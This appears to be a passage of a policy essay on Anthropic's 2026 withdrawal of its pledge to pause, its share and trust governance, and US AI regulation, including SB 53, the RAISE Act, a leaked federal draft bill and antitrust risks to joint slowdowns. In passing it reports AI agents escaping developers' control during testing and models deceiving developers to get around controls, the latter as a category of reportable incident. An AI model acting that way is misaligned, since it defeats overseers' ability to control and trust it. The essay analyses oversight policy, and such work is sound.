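Anthropic had met the ASL-3 standard alone, at what it called "reasonable costs", and no version of the policy had yet forced it to make a large sacrifice. It then withdrew its promise before it had to make one, as critics expect of any safety arrangement at a company that needs to make money. A defender can answer that a company that expects to break a promise should say so early. Anthropic could have kept the old wording and defined the higher levels so loosely that it always met them, but it says it rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose.

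Anthropic had argued since 2023 that a careful company could stay at the frontier. In 2026 it made a concession, arguing that a company would fall behind the frontier if it alone took sufficiently burdensome precautions. These positions are consistent, but together they amount to a much weaker claim than Anthropic's admirers often make about whether safety and competitiveness can coexist.

### Whether growth caused the change

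The timing looks bad for Anthropic. Investors valued it at $380 billion in the month it dropped the pledge, and at $965 billion three months later.

| Date | Anthropic's commitments | Anthropic's business |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | First RSP, with an implied duty to pause | Sales a fraction of OpenAI's |
| May 2025 | Explicit promise to pause, with an exception | $1.2 billion of revenue in the half-year |
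| February 2026 | Promise to pause withdrawn | $14 billion run rate |
| April 2026 | Trust gains a say over outside reviews | $30 billion run rate |
| November 2026 | Next frontier model delayed | Record stock market listing |

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that many now expect it to make some effort on safety but to do nothing that would much interfere with its business plans. He thinks blaming competitive pressure is an oversimplification but not wrong. Anthropic told Business Insider, according to Firstpost, that "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation lay behind the decision. Dario Amodei complained of enormous commercial pressure in the same month.

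But competition is different from growth, and the order of events does not show that growth was the cause. Anthropic had written the exception for careless rivals into its policy by May 2025, when it was a much smaller business, so the argument predates its $380 billion valuation. Some of the obligations that critics mention also came too late to have forced a decision in February. The SpaceX deal became public in May 2026 and ordinary shareholders arrived in November, though Anthropic may already have been planning for both.

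Anthropic's models were also approaching the policy's thresholds at the time. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. In its notes on the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Even a company without investors would have had to decide then whether it could keep its promises.

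Not every later change loosened the policy, even though Anthropic's sales were growing faster than ever. In April, version 3.1 made clear that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, though any company has that freedom. Version 3.2 gave the Trust, an independent body, new power to ask for outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

Records of the board's discussions from February could settle the matter, as could a comparison with a company that had the same rivals and thresholds but much less money at stake. Without either, the safest conclusion is Anthropic's own explanation, that it dropped the promise because it expected to be competing with less careful companies. Its investors and customers are part of why that competition matters, but nobody has shown that they asked for the change.

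### Who can hold Anthropic to its promises

Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may put safety ahead of profit, but they are not required to. They must consider profit, the public benefit, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the law does not specify how much weight to give each. They could defend delaying a profitable model, but they could also defend releasing it on the grounds that the revenue would pay for more safety research.

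The main protection comes from who can vote. Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sold only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the classes as follows:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
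| A | The public and other investors | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through a single share | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

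Public shareholders therefore cannot vote Anthropic into faster growth. Even if all of them wanted Amodei to release a model he thought unsafe, the founders' 50.1% would defeat them. The Trust elects most of the board, and the founders can outvote everyone else on the remaining seats. The business partners that own Class N shares and sell Anthropic much of its computing power have almost no votes. This is a strong answer to the fear that the listing gave control to people who only want profit.

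The Trust's members are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic and to know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Because they choose most of the directors, they could in principle get a chief executive removed for ignoring the company's purpose. But Mowshowitz, who read the governance terms closely, concludes that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the Trust. He expects the founders to largely run the company while they stay, and the Trust to take over once enough of them have left. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body, but not one designed for AI safety.

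In 2023, OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman but could not keep the staff if it did, which gave employees informal power over the decision. Anthropic has given its own employees that kind of power formally. This protects the company's purpose if employees care more about safety than investors do, but endangers it if they care more about the value of their shares, many of which the listing has made easier to sell.

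The arrangements also did not stop the change in February. Under the policy then in force, the board approved revisions "in consultation with" the Trust, so the Trust could not veto the end of the pledge to pause and could have acted only through the directors it had chosen. The structure protects Anthropic's leaders from outside pressure to hurry but gives outsiders hardly any power to slow them down.

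### The pace of work inside the company

Anthropic's growth has paid for more computing power and more capable models, and both have sped up its research. The prospectus presents having AI build its own successors as the core of the business plan. Investors have therefore bought shares in a company that has told them it must speed up its research in the way its safety policy treats as dangerous.

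The policy's threshold for such research is a doubling of the rate of AI progress compared with the pace between 2018 and 2024. METR found that Anthropic develops its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, but this is a slightly different measurement, because the baseline is the company's own recent past and METR attributes most of the gain to AI rather than all of it. Version 3.1 also specified that the threshold refers to progress in what AI can do, so researchers merely getting through twice as much work would not trigger it. Still, the two measures are close, and Anthropic told investors in its November 2 filing that it "may imminently meet" the definition.

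Anthropic had activated part of the policy by the eve of its stock market listing, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). When it crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep complete records of its important development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, study Claude's behaviour more systematically, pursue unusually ambitious security projects, and submit a Risk Report to at least one outside reviewer. None of these plans requires it to stop training.

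Under its old policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. If it had kept that commitment, it might have had to halt training in the same month as the largest initial public offering in history. Nobody can be sure, because Anthropic never finished defining the safeguards for its higher levels. But the timing supports the critics better than anything else in the record, because the commitment would probably have begun to matter within nine months of its withdrawal.

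Critics can also point to Jacob Coxon's resignation. One departure is weak evidence of what employees think at a company that, judging by its revenue per employee, has more than 5,000 staff. But resigning means giving up a job, so it is a stronger signal than signing a statement, as 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies did in July.

### Restraint since the listing

Anthropic has held back since it became a public company. Eleven days after setting its share price, it announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next frontier model. It had earlier kept its Mythos model off general sale. Amodei renewed his pledge that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, and he called the new measures first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". He said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January"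 (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, which suggests that public shareholders don't punish every precaution. They may have thought the delay made an accident or a harsh new law less likely. They may also have agreed with the forecasters who expected it to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, in which case they were rewarding the company for giving up very little. The jump is evidence that the market will tolerate a short delay, but not that it would tolerate one that let a rival overtake Anthropic.

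No rule required Anthropic to make this decision, which counts in favour of its leaders' sincerity but also means they can reverse it without breaking a rule. The company has promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). At about the same time, Amodei will have to decide whether the company's security is good enough to go ahead with the delayed model. If he decides it is not, Anthropic will have to keep waiting while its rivals release new models and it owes its suppliers nearly $6 billion a month.

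## What the argument implies for regulation

People who accept Anthropic's sales record draw three conclusions from it about regulation. Some think rules are unnecessary because the market already rewards safety. Others think companies can bear the cost of rules because a careful company has prospered. Still others think rules are necessary because companies take voluntary precautions only while these cost little or rivals take them too.

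### Three conclusions from the same success

David Sacks comes closest to saying that rules are unnecessary, since he treated the White House Accord as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. This view assumes that the market rewards every kind of safety, but customers show little sign of paying for protection against catastrophe. Even if they did pay, one careless developer could still cause a disaster.

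Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's AI safety law, says it will show "that safety does not stifle success". His statement appears in *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on the bill. Anthropic's record is a useful example for him, and it counts against President Trump's prediction, reported by Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, that strict regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

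Anthropic's success is limited evidence about regulation because Anthropic chose its own precautions, during a boom, and could drop any that proved useless or too expensive. A legislature might choose worse ones, and its rules would also bind companies with less money. But a precaution can cost a company less if its competitors must take it too. A drug company that finds Anthropic's biological filters too strict can buy from a more permissive supplier. If every supplier had to run similar filters, Anthropic would lose fewer of those customers.

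Karpf and Dario Amodei both think that rules are necessary, though they disagree about who should write them. Their best evidence is that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, citing competition and the lack of effective regulation. But compulsory rules could fail too. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that a technology's harms are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Governments can also abuse their powers, as a federal judge found in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. And an American law would not bind Chinese laboratories.

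### What California's SB 53 requires

California has tested the idea that AI companies can follow safety rules and stay competitive. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed State Senator Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill, SB 1047, which would have set up a state board to oversee frontier models. Newsom signed the narrower SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Anthropic took in $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 alone, so those duties applied to it from the beginning. A large developer must:

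- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments and the part that outside evaluators played
- send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger
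- give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish those who report serious dangers

According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a model poses a catastrophic risk if it could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

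SB 53 requires a company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, but it does not set a level of safety that models must meet. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore have let a company drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, but the company would have had to explain the change publicly.

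### Who opposed it, and what it has cost

Anthropic supported the bill, as did a coalition of labour, civil society and AI safety groups. Encode, Nathan Calvin's organisation, was one of the sponsors. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless lawmakers amended it.

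To satisfy opponents, lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also kept companies' assessments of their internal models out of public view. These changes suggest that opponents feared the cost of audits and fines, the burden on smaller developers, and having to reveal secrets. Anthropic already published a safety policy and long reports on its models, so it had to do little more to comply with the remaining requirements.

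Amodei has since said that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of the bill than the one that passed, and that it was not the reason the bill was limited. He describes the harm from that support as political. The maximum penalty is now small for the companies that matter most, since Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter pace.

SB 53 has not stopped Anthropic or OpenAI from prospering. Anthropic's revenue grew severalfold in the law's first nine months in force, and OpenAI's also rose quickly. This supports Wiener only on transparency rules. The industry had already succeeded in getting the most expensive parts removed, so SB 53 provides no evidence about compulsory audits or a regulator that can block the sale of a model.

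There is also little evidence about how well companies have complied. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written a document to meet legal requirements, but the most informative material is confidential. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws when he sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In the complaint, he says that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

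SB 53 may have helped little in this case. During negotiations, lawmakers narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Losing control of a model is reportable only if it results in death or injury, and the July attack injured nobody. Another category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

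OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled. Bonta seeks only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the serious threats to OpenAI are an order to change its practices and the loss of any profits from them.

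New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* predicted that it would become the second major state law on frontier AI, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version in December 2025. The signed version requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days California allows, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which Anthropic also supported.

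### From transparency to the power to block

Anthropic has called for stricter regulation as models have improved. Amodei writes in the June essay that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore asked first for disclosure, which would produce the evidence needed to write better rules later.

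By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence had arrived, mainly because of what Mythos could do to computer systems. He proposed regulating AI models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks.

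Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He added that AI might soon become more like nuclear material than like aircraft, and that governments would then need even stronger powers. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Congress in the same week not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law.

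In November Amodei outlined five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. The last two go well beyond his June proposal because they would restrict how fast a company develops models as well as which ones it sells. Parekh, citing Reuters, says the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic makes itself wait only 14 days.

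If a company finishes a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would let its researchers use the newest model for nearly 90% of the time before the next one arrives. A 90-day wait would reduce that to 25%. The gap between the two waits also fits what Anthropic has said since February, that it will go further if its rivals must do the same.

### The leaked draft bill

The draft federal bill leaked in October 2026, between those two statements. A spokesperson said it represented the proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June, but many safety advocates thought it was weaker. The bill and the proposals differ on three important points.

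| | Amodei's and Anthropic's public position, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private bodies that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| How the government stops a model | It blocks or reverses the release if the risks are unacceptable | Commerce must persuade a federal court |
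| State laws on frontier AI | Congress should leave them alone unless it passes a rigorous federal law | Federal law overrides them |

The court procedure reverses the burden of proof in Amodei's comparison with aircraft. A manufacturer must show that a new airliner is safe before it carries passengers, whereas under the draft a developer could release a model unless the government proved that it was too dangerous. The court would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators.

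The government would also have to meet a high threshold to act. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account that the danger must be foreseeable and imminent, and must threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. California's SB 53 uses the same figures to decide what a company must write about rather than when the government may act.

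Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That rule prevents the crudest corruption, but a developer could still choose an evaluator known for leniency. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators to compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. That competition would weaken the audits that are supposed to stop developers from cutting safety to compete.

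Critics objected most to the draft's override of state law, known as pre-emption. The draft would have displaced SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law while leaving others, such as child safety laws, in place. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would do much the same. Anthropic went further in its draft, trying to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

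Bonta's suit, filed a month after the leak, asks a state court to make OpenAI change how it builds and tests its models. Anthropic's draft might not have barred the whole suit, since part of it concerns misleading statements to the public. But the draft could have given OpenAI a strong argument against an order that halted a dangerous model.

Pre-emption would also have made mistakes in the federal law harder to correct. Hashim notes that the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or defined what counts as a safe model. Because the states would also have been barred from acting, only another act of Congress could have strengthened the rules, which is a strange arrangement for a company that says legislation moves too slowly for AI.

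The draft had some merits. Hashim thinks it is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. A national standard can also be a fair exchange for state laws, since companies that must follow several sets of rules may spend money on paperwork that makes nobody safer. The objection is that Anthropic offered to give up the state laws without getting an adequate federal law in return.

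Anthony Cimino of Anthropic promised to revise the draft's language on state laws. He also said the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. Amodei's November outline supplied some of the missing ideas, so the backlash may have done some good. But legislators can see from a company's private draft what it would settle for, and they may remember that longer than a public essay.

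### Regulatory capture

Karpf accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, which happens when an industry bends rules or regulators to its own advantage. He argues that Anthropic consistently calls for rules, but only ones that give it an advantage over its competitors, and that it will revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

Whether he is right depends on the rule. Compliance usually favours large companies because it costs them about as much as it costs small ones. If a testing regime cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold, but about 0.03% for Anthropic, going by its third-quarter sales. Exempting smaller developers removes most of this advantage, which is one good reason for the threshold in SB 53.

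| Rule | Likely effect on competition | Likely cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and risk reports | Favours large companies slightly, unless small ones are exempt | Very low, since it already publishes them |
| Compulsory testing by outsiders | Favours large companies, and those that already admit evaluators | Low |
| Override of state laws | Helps every large developer | Negative, since it removes duties |
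| Power to block a release | Falls mainly on the companies with the strongest models | Potentially a whole generation of products |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before using a model for AI research | Slows companies that automate most, but may also protect the leader | High, since automated research is the core of its business plan |

Anthropic's support for the rules in the first two rows is weak evidence that it puts safety first, because those rules would require other companies to do what it already does. Its support is also weak evidence of regulatory capture. Trade associations whose members include large technology companies fought SB 53, and they probably would not have done so if it had protected their members from competition. Anthropic could also have joined the opposition, which would have been less trouble.

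The power to block a release is a better test, and Anthropic's record on it is mixed. Amodei publicly called for the power in June, and the company then drafted a bill that would have made it very hard to use. Self-interest explains this well, but so does the fear Hashim described, that officials would abuse the power. Mowshowitz prefers that courts review the decision after the model is withdrawn, which would address that fear without leaving a dangerous model on sale during the review.

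The speed limit would probably hurt Anthropic most, and it is the best reply to Karpf's claim that the company supports only rules that help it. But a common speed limit might suit whichever company is ahead, because rivals who can't use new models to accelerate research have one less way to catch up. The details would be more informative, such as whether Anthropic still supports a 90-day wait when a bill contains one and a competitor is about to overtake it.

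Karpf proposes that governments enforce the laws they already have. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. No AI company helped to write the older laws that Bonta is using in California, so the charge of capture hardly applies to them. But liability under these laws usually comes after the harm, which is little help against a catastrophe. A regulator that tests models in advance has to consult AI companies, because the technical knowledge it needs is found mostly inside a few of them, but it can do so without letting them write the bill.

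### The antitrust problem

If a slowdown is too expensive for one company, the obvious solution is for the main companies to slow down together. American competition law makes this risky. Competitors may generally not agree to limit what they produce, and a court can order those that do to pay customers three times their losses. A company that delays a model on its own, as Anthropic did in November 2026, avoids this legal risk, but its rivals remain free to take its customers.

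On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of all paying subscribers in the country. As Huamani summarises their argument, Amodei publicly proposed that the industry slow down, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs argue that these statements amounted to an agreement among the chief rivals that AI should improve more slowly than it would under competition, and that subscribers would therefore get less for their money.

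The second step looks weakest. Courts distinguish an agreement from separate decisions to act similarly, and a chief executive can say that a proposal is right without promising to follow it. The companies also kept releasing models. But the case could become much stronger if they did what Amodei wants and agreed on common limits among themselves.

If AI companies agreed to limit how fast they release models, showing that the limits made people safer would not be enough to defend the agreement under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, which the society defended by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception. A judge might see a joint safety standard,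 such as a shared test for biological risk, quite differently from a joint limit on speed, and companies in many industries do set standards together. The legal risk grows as an agreement comes closer to a promise by every company to release less.

Amodei foresaw the problem in his September essay, which asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to enable them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. They could both be right, since companies can give evaluators access or improve security without agreeing on anything with each other, but could not negotiate a common pace without legal risk.

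The waiver has little support. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Hawley's worry is reasonable, because people allowed to meet to discuss how fast to release models could easily go on to discuss prices.

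The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the largest companies control its safety. He and Amodei therefore agree that the companies should not settle AI safety alone. If Congress set a speed limit, each company would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with its rivals.

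Competition law allows companies to copy one another's precautions individually but discourages them from promising to act together. Without such a promise, companies are least likely to take the most expensive precautions, such as a long pause. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that the race to the top will be enough.

### Congress after the midterms

Before the November 2026 elections, a federal AI law looked unlikely. Trump had called the effort to limit AI a "conspiracy", most Republicans followed him, and the White House Accord was voluntary. Democrats then won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Congress may soon make companies answer under oath the questions about incidents that Bonta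 has been asking in California.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a rival group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had raised more than $100 million to oppose strict rules. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judges that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety ones did well. But it finds little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the new majority won its seats mainly on other issues.

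Anthropic may have donated in support of candidates who promised binding rules because it wanted those rules, or because it wanted influence over how they were written. It could call for tough rules at little risk while Congress was unlikely to enact any. A strong bill now has a chance of passing in the new Congress, which will make it easier to tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

Bills that have not passed by early January lapse, so the supporters of the FRONTIER Act will probably have to introduce it again. They will also have to renegotiate its central bargain, in which companies accept federal rules and the states lose some of their power. Democratic leaders who want sweeping action have less reason than before to accept weak federal rules in order to get a national standard, especially while California, New York and Illinois have laws in force or on the way.

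According to Transformer, strong legislation has become much more likely, but Trump could still veto it. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses, and therefore many Republican votes.
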